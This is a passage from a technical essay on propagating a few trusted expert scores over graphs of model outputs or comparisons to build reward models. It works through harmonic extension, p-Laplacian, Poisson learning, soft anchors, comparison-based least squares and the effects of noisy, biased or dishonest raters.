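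This is still an average of the neighbours' scores, but it gives more weight to neighbours whose scores are further from the node's own. Flores Rios and colleagues report that, with a fixed number of anchors, the limiting problem has a solution that joins smoothly onto the anchors' scores if and only if p is greater than d.

Finite graphs must also satisfy a condition from Calder and colleagues' work on label rates: nε^p must be far below 1, where n is the number of outputs and ε is the graph's connection radius. For a million outputs in ten dimensions, the smallest radius that keeps the graph connected is about 0.33 if we set the unknown constants to one. Then nε^p is about 4.5 for p = 11 and 0.05 for p = 15, so p may have to be well above the dimension. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) proves that imposing the anchors' scores in a different way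 lets the radius shrink more slowly.

The equations are no longer linear, so superposition fails. An anchor has no fixed influence on a free node, and after a correction to one trusted score everything must be solved again. Until recently the computation was also slow. Livne (2026), in *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning*, starts from the p = 2 solution, raises p in steps, and at each step solves a short series of linear problems. The program handled a social network with 68 million edges in minutes. On MNIST with one label per digit, p = 3 was right 64% of the time and p = 2 only 36%, but with five labels per digit they were about equal. (Livne's method pulls labelled nodes towards their labels without fixing them, so the 36% is not directly comparable with the 16% above.)

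As p grows without limit, the method becomes Lipschitz extension, which minimises the largest weighted difference across any edge. Many assignments can share the same largest difference, so the method then minimises the next largest, and so on. If all edges have equal weight, each free score is the midpoint between its highest and lowest neighbours. In the six-node graph, the scores of answers 1 to 4 are 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, so the score rises by equal steps along the shortest route from A to B.

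This method avoids flattening in any dimension with any number of anchors. One weakness is that only two neighbours determine each score. If an output has 50 neighbours at 0.5 and one mistaken edge to an output at 1, averaging gives it 0.51 but Lipschitz extension gives it 0.75. On graphs that join all outputs within a fixed distance, the method's scores also don't depend on how densely the outputs are packed, so it cannot concentrate score changes in the gaps between clusters. Flores Rios and his co-authors prove that this second weakness disappears on graphs that join each output to its nearest neighbours, which are more common in practice.

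A compromise is to mix the neighbours' average with the midpoint. *The game theoretic p-Laplacian and semi-supervised learning with few labels* (Calder, 2017) proves that such a mixture also has a well-behaved limit with a fixed number of anchors, again for p above d. "Game theoretic" refers to a game that replaces the random walk. Some steps are random, and at the others a coin toss decides which of two players moves, one aiming for high-scoring anchors and the other for low-scoring ones. Because the players steer, where the walk ends still depends on where it began.

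**Powers of the Laplacian.** Minimising fᵀ L^s f for a power s above 1 also penalises rapid changes in slope. Weihs and Thorpe (2023), in *Consistency of Fractional Graph-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning with Finite Labels*, hold the anchors' scores fixed and find that even with s above d/2, scores still flatten when the graph has too many connections. In ten dimensions s would have to exceed 5, and the sixth power of L links outputs up to six edges apart, which makes the equations harder to solve accurately.

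These scores can go beyond the anchors' range. Take four outputs in a row, with the second anchored at 0 and the third at 1. Harmonic extension gives the end outputs 0 and 1, but with s = 2 they get −0.5 and 1.5, because the method continues the slope between the anchors. A reward model could therefore score an unseen answer higher than the best answer the experts have read, which no method based on averaging can do. That higher score may be unjustified, since the only evidence for it is that quality was rising in that direction.

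**Heavier weights near anchors.** In *Properly-Weighted Graph Laplacian for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), Calder and Slepčev multiply each edge weight by a factor that grows near the anchors as distance^(−α). They prove that the scores converge to a smooth solution that matches the anchors if α is greater than d − 2. Otherwise, the anchors lose their influence. They also prove that an earlier method, which strengthens only the edges that touch an anchor, still produces scores that flatten as the number of outputs grows.

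For graded scores, the great advantage of this remedy is that it is still harmonic extension on a different graph, so uniqueness and superposition still hold. But the weights can become extreme. In ten dimensions with α = 9, the factor at a distance of 0.1 from an anchor is about two million times the factor at 0.5.

The developer also has to know the dimension to choose α. Bungert and his co-authors describe a variant that avoids this by solving a Poisson equation for the factor. Near an anchor, the solution grows as distance^(2−d). Each edge weight is multiplied by the solution's values at both its ends, so α is effectively 2d − 4, which is greater than d − 2 in every dimension above two. In their example with two anchors, the scores change smoothly from one anchor's value to the other's.

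### Fitting a few smooth patterns

A different approach rules out spikes from the start. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian are patterns of scores that L only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Those with the smallest eigenvalues vary most slowly over the graph, and on a connected graph the very first is constant. If φ₁, …, φ_K are the first K patterns, the method sets

f(i) = c₁φ₁(i) + … + c_K φ_K(i)

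and chooses the coefficients c₁ to c_K to fit the trusted scores as closely as possible. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) describes this as one of the earliest graph methods for semi-supervised learning, and notes that the last step can be a regression, which suits graded outputs.

With fewer patterns than anchors, the fit usually doesn't match the anchors' scores exactly. It also misses any variation in quality that the chosen patterns cannot represent, and like the higher powers, it can produce scores outside the anchors' range. Most of the computation goes into finding the patterns. After that, adding a trusted score only requires another small regression, so developers could compare different values of K on hidden anchors with little extra computation.

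The 2026 paper's own method chooses its scores to maximise the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring a set of positive scores would leave it unchanged. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that the scores are correct as grades.

The following table compares the methods on the properties that matter most for grades.

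| Method | Avoids flattening with a fixed number of anchors | Keeps anchor scores exactly | Stays within the anchors' range | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic extension | Only in one dimension, with short enough edges | Yes | Yes | One linear problem |
| Poisson learning | Yes | No | No fixed scale | One linear problem |
| p-Laplacian | If p > d and edges are short enough | Yes | Yes | A series of linear problems |
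| Lipschitz extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeated nonlinear updates |
| Power s of the Laplacian | If s > d/2 and the graph is not too highly connected | Yes | No | One linear problem, hard to solve accurately |
| Heavier weights near anchors | If α > d − 2 | Yes | Yes | One linear problem, with extreme weights in high dimensions |
| A few eigenvectors | Narrow spikes are ruled out | Usually not | No | Computing the eigenvectors |

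All of these methods are for graphs of outputs, where developers choose how to combine scores. In a graph of raters, people combine the scores themselves, and developers can't make them use a different rule.

### How large are the gains?

*Exact Combinatorial Multi-Class Graph Cuts for Semi-Supervised Learning*, a 2026 conference paper by Omati, Salajeghe and colleagues, compares several of these methods on three sets of images: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). Their method, CombCut, assigns every image to a class so as to minimize the total weight of the edges between images in different classes. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over 20 random choices of labels.

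| Method | MNIST, 1 label per class | MNIST, 5 | FashionMNIST, 1 | FashionMNIST, 5 | CIFAR-10, 1 | CIFAR-10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic extension | 18.9 | 75.2 | 17.6 | 56.8 | 14.0 | 58.8 |
| Lipschitz extension | 64.7 | 84.4 | 48.5 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 71.9 |
| p-Laplacian, p = 3 | 72.7 | 92.5 | 53.8 | 69.5 | 63.8 | 77.3 |
| Poisson learning | 92.9 | 96.3 | 60.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
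| CombCut | 95.9 | 97.4 | 57.4 | 72.1 | 75.7 | 81.6 |

With one label per class, every alternative is far more accurate than harmonic extension. But a guarantee against flattening is a poor guide to accuracy. Lipschitz extension has this guarantee in every dimension, yet it is less accurate than the p-Laplacian with p = 3, which has it only for data of fewer than three dimensions. The method that strengthens only the edges touching an anchor provably flattens in the limit, but it still reached 94.6% accuracy on MNIST with five labels per digit in *Poisson Learning*'s tests.

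CombCut's results don't transfer to grades. The method needs the number of images in each class as an input, and it returns a class without a score. Developers could treat five grade levels as five classes, but CombCut penalizes neighbours with grades 1 and 2 as much as neighbours with grades 1 and 5.

Robertson, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances*, relax the anchors differently. For two classes, they minimise the p-Laplacian energy without fixing any individual anchor's score, requiring only that the average score of one class's anchors exceed the other's by 1. With p = 2, the resulting scores are the Poisson scores, shifted and rescaled, apart from a preliminary step that spreads each label over nearby nodes.

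As expected, the accuracies on MNIST are close. With one label per digit, Poisson learning scored 95.8% in their tests, and the two versions of their method with p = 2, one of which uses known class sizes, scored 95.4% and 96.6%. A further refinement reached 97.5%, the same as the corresponding refinement of Poisson learning. The gains were larger on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. With one label per class, the better version classified 63.1% of papers correctly, compared with 57.4% for Poisson learning.

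Poisson learning's accuracy on MNIST with one label per digit was 90.2% in the 2020 tests, 92.9% in the tests by Omati and his co-authors, and 95.8% in these tests. That spread is larger than the gap between the leading methods in either recent paper, so small differences between papers mean little.

Harmonic extension overtakes Poisson learning when labels are plentiful. It scored 81.8% to Poisson learning's 76.0% with 100 labels per class on Cora, and 98.3% to 97.2% with 4,000 labels per digit on MNIST. On well-clustered data, the change can come with far fewer labels. In *Poisson Learning*, harmonic extension reached about 95% on MNIST with 16 labels per digit, or 0.23% of the images. Developers with enough anchors to avoid flattening have little reason to give up exact anchor scores.

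Reward models also have to score new outputs throughout training. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) calls Poisson learning the strongest classical method in its setting, but points out that both Poisson learning and harmonic extension have to solve the whole system again for each new item. A developer could instead give a new output the average of its neighbours' current scores, which is a good approximation as long as adding the output would barely change the other scores.

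### What no rule can recover

All these accuracies are for classes, so they don't measure how large the errors in graded scores would be. For Lipschitz extension, those errors have a limit. Let each edge's length be one over its weight, and suppose the true score changes by at most K per unit of distance along the edges. If an output is at distance r from its nearest anchor, its true score is within Kr of the anchor's score. Its computed score is too, because the method makes the steepest change as small as possible, and the true scores already fit the anchors with no change steeper than K. The error is therefore at most 2Kr, however few anchors there are.

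No rule can improve on this by more than a factor of two without further assumptions. Suppose every anchor has a score of 0.5. Quality might rise by K for each unit of distance from the nearest anchor, or it might fall by K. The anchors' scores are the same in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both and is off by at least Kr at distance r in one of them.

r is large when the data has many dimensions. With 1,000 anchors spread over a ten-dimensional data set one unit wide, a typical output is about half a unit from the nearest anchor. If quality can change by 1 over one unit of distance, any rule could score some outputs wrong by 0.5. Changing the rule can prevent flat scores, but accurate scores also require more anchors or a measure of similarity in which quality varies in fewer directions.

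The likeness measure can also be trained. *GLL* (Brown, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes harmonic extension the last layer of a neural network. Some labelled images act as anchors, the layer predicts the labels of others, and training uses the errors to adjust the features from which the graph is built. This classified images better than a standard final layer in most of the paper's experiments, especially those with few labels. The same design could learn a graph for grades if it predicted trusted scores and minimised the squared error, but training the features on trusted scores would leave fewer for testing them.

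## What if the trusted raters are noisy, or only compare outputs?

A rule that holds trusted scores fixed also holds the raters' mistakes fixed. Suppose each trusted score is the true score plus an independent random error with mean 0 and variance σ². By superposition, harmonic extension adds these errors to each free score in proportion to the anchors' influence. The resulting error at free node i has variance

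σ² Σₐ H(i,a)²

In the six-node graph, A and B each have an influence of 1/2 on node 2, so the variance there is σ²(1/4 + 1/4) = σ²/2. Their influences on node 1 are 5/8 and 3/8, so the variance there is 17σ²/32. If the experts' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the resulting errors at these two nodes have standard deviations of about 0.07. Any error from a poor graph is additional.

Spreading the influence over more anchors reduces the noise, giving a variance of σ²/m when m anchors have equal influence. But if every anchor has the same influence on every free node, all the free nodes get the same score, so the least noisy scores can also be the least informative. An output that depends mainly on one anchor gets a more distinctive score, but it also takes on most of that anchor's error.

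Group Relative Policy Optimization uses the gaps between scores, and with two anchors, noise scales all of these gaps by the same factor. For example, the gap between nodes 3 and 1 is always a quarter of the gap between B and A. Standardising the scores in a group of free answers removes this factor, so the errors affect training only if they reverse the order of A and B. Every gap then changes sign, and training encourages the worse answers. If the two true scores differ by 0.1 and σ is also 0.1, this happens about 24% of the time. Two noisy anchors should therefore be far apart in quality.

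### Anchors that can move

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the labels contained no noise, but they suggested a way to handle noisy ones: attach an extra node to each labelled node and move the label to the extra node. The original node becomes a *soft anchor*, and the trusted score pulls on it with a finite strength, given by the weight c of the new edge.

In the six-node graph, suppose the extra nodes for A and B have scores 0 and 1, with c = 1. In the circuit picture, this adds a resistance of 1 at each end of the original circuit. One volt across the original circuit produced a current of 3/8 from B to A, so its resistance was 8/3. The added resistances raise the total to 14/3, which reduces the current to 3/14. A's score is therefore 3/14, and node 1's is 3/7. By symmetry, node 3's score is 4/7 and B's is 11/14, while nodes 2 and 4 stay at 1/2.

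The table shows how the scores and their noise depend on c, with variances in units of σ².

| Strength c | A | Node 1 | Node 3 | B | Noise variance at A | Noise variance at node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.384 | 0.616 | 0.965 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.441 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.559 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

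Softer anchors reduce the noise but also compress the grades, and here they compress the grades much more than they reduce the noise at the free nodes. At c = 1, the gap between nodes 1 and 3 shrinks from 0.25 to 0.14, while the noise variance at node 1 falls only from 0.53 to 0.51. Averaging two raters can remove at most half of the variance, and fixed anchors already remove nearly that much.

Soft anchors help more when trusted scores lie close together on the graph. Suppose experts have scored ten outputs, with an edge of weight 1 between every pair. Fixed anchors keep each error in full. Soft anchors with c = 1 reduce the noise variance at each output to about 0.11σ², because they pull each output's score close to the average of all ten. But they also shrink any real differences among the outputs to one eleventh of their size.

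The same scores come from minimising a sum of two penalties. If y(a) is the trusted score of anchor a, the sum is

Σₐ c (f(a) − y(a))² + Σ w(i,j) (f(i) − f(j))²

with each edge counted once. The first part penalises departures from the trusted scores and the second is the Dirichlet energy. At the minimum, each soft anchor satisfies

f(a) = (c y(a) + Σⱼ w(a,j) f(j)) / (c + d(a))

where d(a) is its total edge weight in the original graph. The effect of c therefore depends on how well connected the anchor is. With c = 1 and fifty neighbours of weight 1, the trusted score makes up only 1/51 of the average. This also means that soft anchors can hide flattening without curing it. The spikes disappear because the anchors sink to the level of the scores around them.

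### How strong should the pull be?

The Gaussian field gives an answer. Write τ for the typical size of its differences between neighbours, since σ now refers to the raters' errors. If those errors are normal, multiplying the field's density by the density of the errors gives the probability of each list of scores after seeing the ratings. The most probable list minimises the sum above with

c = τ²/σ²

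This is Gaussian-process regression, which treats the unknown values as jointly normal and updates them on noisy observations. If neighbours typically differ by 0.2 and the raters' errors are typically 0.1, c should be 4. Averaging four independent ratings of each anchor cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises c to 16. As the errors approach zero, c grows without limit and the anchors become fixed again.

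If this model is right, softening the anchors lowers the expected error even though it compresses the scores. When τ and σ are equal and c = 1, the expected squared error at A is 0.79σ², compared with σ² for a fixed anchor. Noise contributes 0.66σ² of that and compression 0.12σ². Softening two distant anchors mainly improves their own scores, and at node 1 the total error falls only from 1.16σ² to 1.14σ².

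Developers have to estimate the two variances. They can estimate σ² from repeated independent ratings of the same outputs, and compare values of c by measuring the error on hidden anchors. Noise in the hidden scores inflates this error, but equally for every c.

Theory offers less practical help. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Max-Margin Graph Cuts*, Kveton, Valko and colleagues (2010) prove an error bound for soft labels with an additional penalty γ that pulls every score towards 0, the neutral value between their labels of −1 and 1. The bound shrinks properly as labels are added only if γ grows at least as fast as the number of labels to the power 3/2. With the unknown constant set to 1, 100 labels require γ = 1,000. At a node with a total edge weight of 10, a random walk would then stop at the neutral value with probability 0.99 at each step, so the scores would carry almost no information.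 Kveton and colleagues call the bound impractical for choosing γ and use a validation set instead.

*Estimating a smooth function on a large graph by Bayesian Laplacian regularisation* (2015) shows that a Bayesian choice of smoothing is the best possible on very large graphs if the shape of the graph and the smoothness of the true scores meet certain conditions. Developers can examine the graph's shape, but they can't directly check the smoothness of scores that nobody has given, so they still need hidden anchors.

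### Errors that all the raters share

Independent errors average out because some are positive and others negative, but an error common to all the raters doesn't. If every rater's scores are too high by b, every free score is also too high by b, because the anchors' influences on it add up to 1. Adding more anchors or making them soft doesn't remove this error.

Most real errors lie between these two cases. If any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance at free node i is

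σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) Σₐ H(i,a)²)

With 100 equally influential anchors and σ = 0.1, independent errors leave a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation rises to 0.051, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.05.

Group Relative Policy Optimization cancels a constant bias, but not one that depends on the output. Suppose the experts overrate long answers by 0.1, and the graph joins mostly answers of similar length. Long free answers then inherit most of the extra 0.1 and short ones inherit little, so training favours length. Testing on hidden anchors won't reveal the problem, because the hidden scores contain the same bias. Finding it takes raters with different weaknesses, or an objective check such as running the code that an answer contains. (A dishonest rater is a separate problem, since a liar can choose where to err.)

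Raters may also use the scale differently. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (Shavit, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven people judged the depth in one drawing. Their results correlated very highly, but their scale factors differed markedly. A high correlation between experts' scores is therefore not evidence that 0.8 means the same to all of them.

Shavit works out how much overlap is needed to put such raters on one scale, assuming that they differ only in their zero points and units. If each shared item has exactly two raters, there must be two separate sets of shared items, each linking all the raters. This takes at least 2(M − 1) shared items for M raters, or 18 for ten. (Shavit calls any shared item an "anchor", whether or not its score is known.) The scale's overall zero point and unit are still undetermined, but two agreed scores could fix them.

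### Fitting scores to differences

A rater's zero point doesn't affect comparisons, because subtracting one score from another cancels it. Comparisons, the usual training data for reward models, form their own graph. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) represents each comparison as an arrow from the rejected item to the preferred one.

The mathematics is simplest when raters also state how much better one output is. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, model each report as the true difference between two scores plus a random error. Let z(i,j) be the average reported lead of output i over output j, and let w(i,j) be the number of times raters compared them. The least-squares scores minimise

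Σ w(i,j) (f(i) − f(j) − z(i,j))²

Setting the derivative with respect to f(i) to zero gives

Σⱼ w(i,j) (f(i) − f(j)) = Σⱼ w(i,j) z(i,j)

The left side is the graph Laplacian applied to the scores. The right side, s(i), is the total margin by which raters put output i ahead of the others. The whole system is therefore Lf = s. Dividing by the total weight d(i) makes it easier to interpret:

f(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) (f(j) + z(i,j)) / d(i)

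Each comparison estimates output i's score as the other output's score plus i's reported lead, and the fitted score is the average of these estimates. A narrow win over a strong output can therefore give a higher estimate than a wide win over a weak one. Csató (2015), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, shows that a form of repeated updating reaches the fitted scores in almost all cases.

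If every z(i,j) is 0, the formula becomes the harmonic condition, so harmonic extension treats each edge as a report that two outputs are tied. This helps explain why it flattens scores when anchors are rare, since the presumed ties then far outnumber the trusted scores.

Comparisons alone do not determine the overall level of the scores. Singh and colleagues prove that one additional constraint makes the solution unique if and only if the graph is connected. If the graph has several disconnected pieces, each needs its own constraint, which a single anchor in that piece provides. Engineers face the same problem when sensors measure only their positions relative to one another. *An exponential-rate consensus-based algorithms for estimation from relative measurements* (2026) resolves it by setting the value at one reference node to 0.

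With only one anchor, harmonic extension gives every output that anchor's score. With comparisons, one anchor can be enough to grade all the outputs. In the six-node graph, harmonic extension cannot produce scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for answers 1, 2 and 3, whatever scores A and B have. But suppose raters report that answer 1 beats A by 0.2, answer 2 beats answer 1 by 0.7, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 0.2 and loses to answer 2 by 0.5. With A fixed at 0, these reports give exactly those three scores.

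Loops in the graph also expose some errors. If raters had put answer 3 ahead of answer 1 by 0.5 instead, the comparisons would contradict each other: answer 2 would be ahead of answer 1 by 0.7 directly, but by 1.0 through answer 3. Least squares would divide the discrepancy of 0.3 equally among the three comparisons, so answer 2 would end up 0.8 ahead of answer 1. The comparison between A and answer 1 is not part of any loop, so an error there would go unnoticed and shift all the other scores. Loops can't reveal a shared preference for long answers either, because a consistent bonus for length doesn't make the comparisons contradict each other.

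### How accurate is the gap between two scores?

From here on, let σ² be the variance of the error in one reported difference, and suppose that the errors are independent. Singh and his co-authors show that the covariance matrix of the fitted scores is σ²L⁺. Here L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Laplacian, which takes the place of an inverse because L has none. The variance of the gap between outputs i and j is therefore

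σ² (L⁺(i,i) + L⁺(j,j) − 2L⁺(i,j))

*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) defines *effective resistance* as the expression in brackets. It is the electrical resistance you would measure between the two nodes if each comparison were a one-ohm resistor.

The effective resistance between A and B in the six-node graph is 8/3. The edges A-1 and 3-B each contribute 1. Nodes 1 and 3 are connected by a direct route with resistance 1 and a route through node 2 with resistance 2, which together have a resistance of 2/3. The variance of the gap between A and B is therefore 8σ²/3. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.1, the gap has a standard error of about 0.16.

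The choice of pairs matters as much as the number of comparisons. Suppose raters make 45 comparisons among ten outputs. If they compare every pair once, each gap has a variance of 0.2σ². If they arrange the outputs in a line and compare each adjacent pair five times, adjacent gaps have the same variance, but the gap between the two ends has a variance of 1.8σ². If they compare nine outputs with one common reference five times each, the gap between any two of the nine has a variance of 0.4σ². Singh and his co-authors find that lines are also worst and complete graphs best in larger graphs. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also uses the Laplacian to decide which pairs to compare.

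Error need not grow much with distance from the anchor. In *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, Barooah and Hespanha (2009) study how the variance of the error grows with distance from a single reference node. It grows in proportion to distance in graphs that resemble a line, but only logarithmically in graphs that resemble a two-dimensional grid. In graphs that resemble a three-dimensional grid, it stays below a fixed limit, so one reference node may be enough however large the graph is. Barooah and Hespanha warn that the number of edges per node is a poor guide to which case applies.

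High dimension, which damages harmonic extension, is therefore an advantage here. In the large graphs that von Luxburg, Radl and Hein studied, the resistance between nodes i and j is close to 1/d(i) + 1/d(j). If two outputs in such a graph have 20 comparisons each, the variance of the gap between their scores is only about 0.1σ², even if no rater has compared them directly.

Connecting n outputs takes at least n − 1 comparisons, and comparing each of a million outputs with 20 others would take ten million. Trusted experts can't supply that many. Cheaper raters or language models could, with the experts providing only the anchor, but a single trusted score corrects only the overall level of the scores, not the cheaper raters' other biases. Adding more anchors would correct some of those biases.

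### Combining comparisons with similarity

A developer can also combine a limited number of comparisons with presumed ties between similar outputs. Qiu and colleagues describe reward models with a graph that has edges for both comparisons and ties. They measure uncertainty by "inference distance", the variance of the estimated gap between two outputs along the best single path connecting them. They prove that the variances of the steps along a path add up, as resistances do in series.

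Resistance also accounts for parallel paths. The best path from A to B has three edges and a variance of 3σ², while least squares, which uses all the edges, gives 8σ²/3. The difference is small here, but with ten outputs and every pair compared once, the best path's variance is five times the least-squares variance. Qiu and his co-authors describe ignoring the weaker paths as an approximation, but in densely connected data it could greatly overstate the uncertainty.

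Their theory favours comparing answers that branch from shared openings only when the task is diverse and the uncertainty along similarity edges does not become negligible. If that uncertainty does become negligible on a diverse task, independently written answers are better. On less diverse tasks, the two designs are equally good for large data sets.

In the experiments, the branching design won 74% of the time on conversation, 63% on grade-school mathematics and 58% on summaries of dialogues. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied the training comparisons in place of humans and also judged the results, so its preferences may have affected both. Checking the mathematics against known answers avoids this problem, and by that measure the branching design got 51% of the questions right, compared with 43% for the standard one.

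### When raters report only the winner

Most preference data record which answer won but not by how much. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such data, output i beats output j with probability

e^f(i) / (e^f(i) + e^f(j))

The logarithm of the odds is then f(i) − f(j). *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) uses this to turn wins into score differences. Raters compare each linked pair k times, and z(i,j) is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For example, seven wins and three losses give log(7/3), or about 0.85. The scores again come from solving Lf = s.

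For large k, they prove that the relative error in estimated quality is at most on the order of the square root of resistance divided by k, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the outputs are. The restriction to large k matters because the estimated difference is infinite if, for example, one output wins all ten comparisons.

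These scores are in log-odds, so the gap between two outputs' scores depends on how consistent the raters are. If the raters become more careful, the better output wins more often and the gap grows, although neither output has changed. One anchor therefore fixes the level of the scores, but converting them into grades requires at least a second anchor with a different score. Even then, the conversion is linear only if the Bradley–Terry model holds on the experts' scale.

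Comparisons are most informative when the two outputs are evenly matched. If output i has probability p of winning each of k comparisons, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1/(k p(1 − p)). With 100 comparisons, that is 0.04 for evenly matched outputs and 0.21 when one of them wins 95% of the time.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, find a similar effect when language models judge other language models. Their "anchor" is a model that all the others are compared against, and its own score is not fixed. They tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all pairs of models. Anchors from the middle of the ranking worked best. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and 0.82 when it was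 o3, the strongest. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons could not help rank the others.

Outputs of middling quality therefore make the best references for comparisons. Harmonic extension needs extreme anchors, so developers who use both methods need both kinds of output.

Don-Yehiya and her co-authors also report a result that looks like shared bias. Adding prompts made the ranking based on all pairs more stable but barely changed the average correlation with a human ranking, which was about 0.5 on the full set. The judge's own preferences could explain this, but so could a difference in prompts, because the human ranking came from a public leaderboard that used different ones.

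### Separating quality from disagreement

A split vote is ambiguous. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the two may be almost equally good, or one may be much better on average but controversial. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe each output by a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which measures how much opinions of it vary. The first of two outputs then wins with probability

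Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Adding a constant to every r leaves all these probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number. No quantity of comparisons can determine the level or the scale.

Their solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each output, whether it is better than a low threshold t₁ and whether it is better than a higher one t₂. They call the answers "anchor labels", although these fix the thresholds on the scale and not the score of any output. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

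s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.8. If 93% of raters put an output above the first and 31% put it above the second, then z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so s = 0.2 and r = 0.7. For another output, the percentages are 77% and 40%, which give s = 0.4 and the same r. Using only one threshold would have been misleading, since the first output looks better at 0.4 and the second at 0.8.

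The spread of the scores also indicates how far to trust their average. With ten independent raters, the mean score has a variance of 0.004 for the first output and 0.016 for the second. If both means are used as soft anchors, the first should be four times as strong.

The formulas require the two probabilities, but one pair of answers per output isn't enough to determine them. In the experiments, a neural network estimated them by learning from many outputs at once. The labels came from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model instead of trusted people. The model scored the responses, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores.

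The results were mostly favourable. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the best version of the new method trained on one data set of human preferences was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the same comparisons. On a second benchmark, Bradley–Terry scored 59.3% and that version of the new method scored 56.3%. The comparison isn't a clean test of the theory, because the labels gave the new method information from another model that the baselines never received. A fairer test would give the baselines the same labels in some other form.

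Fang and colleagues also reduced the number of labels. With half the labels, accuracy fell only slightly and was still higher than nearly all the baselines. But the four data sets contain roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons, so even half the labels is far more than a small group of experts could supply.

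## What can a dishonest rater do to the scores?

Honest mistakes fall wherever they happen to fall, but a dishonest rater can choose where to err and by how much. The equations offer no protection, because nothing in them distinguishes a trusted anchor from any other node whose score stays fixed. Suppose an opponent captures node 4 in the six-node graph and holds it at a score c, while A stays at 0 and B at 1. The conditions at the remaining free nodes are then

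3f(1) = f(2) + f(3)
3f(2) = f(1) + f(3) + c
3f(3) = f(1) + f(2) + 1

Let S be the sum of the three unknown scores. Adding each node's own score to both sides gives 4f(1) = S, 4f(2) = S + c and 4f(3) = S + 1. These add up to 4S = 3S + 1 + c, so S = 1 + c, and therefore

f(1) = (1 + c)/4, f(2) = (1 + 2c)/4, f(3) = (2 + c)/4

| Score held at node 4 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
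| 0.5 (its score as a free node) | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| −5 | −1.000 | −2.250 | −0.750 | −1.33 |

The finished scores don't reveal the capture. When c is 0, node 4 and A each have a score of 0 and a single neighbour with a score of 0.25. B's score differs from its neighbour's by 0.5, so a search for the fixed scores that differ most from their neighbours' would flag B first, although B is honest.

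Developers can limit the damage by clipping, which means moving any score outside the agreed range to the nearest end of it. With a range from 0 to 1, node 2 can only end up between 0.25 and 0.75. Developers have to clip the raters' scores before averaging. If they average with the −5 and clip only the results, nodes 1, 2 and 3 all get 0, which is worse than if they had clipped the −5 first.

A dishonest score can change what a language model learns even after clipping. Suppose the nodes are answers, and answers 1, 2 and 3 form one group in Group Relative Policy Optimization. The group's mean score is (1 + c)/3, and answer 2's score exceeds it by (2c − 1)/12. Whoever controls c therefore decides whether training encourages or discourages answer 2. At c = 0, training discourages answer 2 as much as answer 1, which would otherwise have scored lower than answer 2.

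### Some positions do more damage

Like any other new anchor, a captured node shifts each free score in proportion to its influence on that score. The next table shows the effect of capturing each free node in turn and holding it at 0.

| Captured node | Average influence on the other free nodes | Their mean score before | Their mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
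| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Node 3 is the worst one to lose because B's only edge leads to it. Once node 3 has a fixed score, no random walk from the other free nodes can reach B, so B, an honest anchor, loses all its influence even though its own score hasn't changed.

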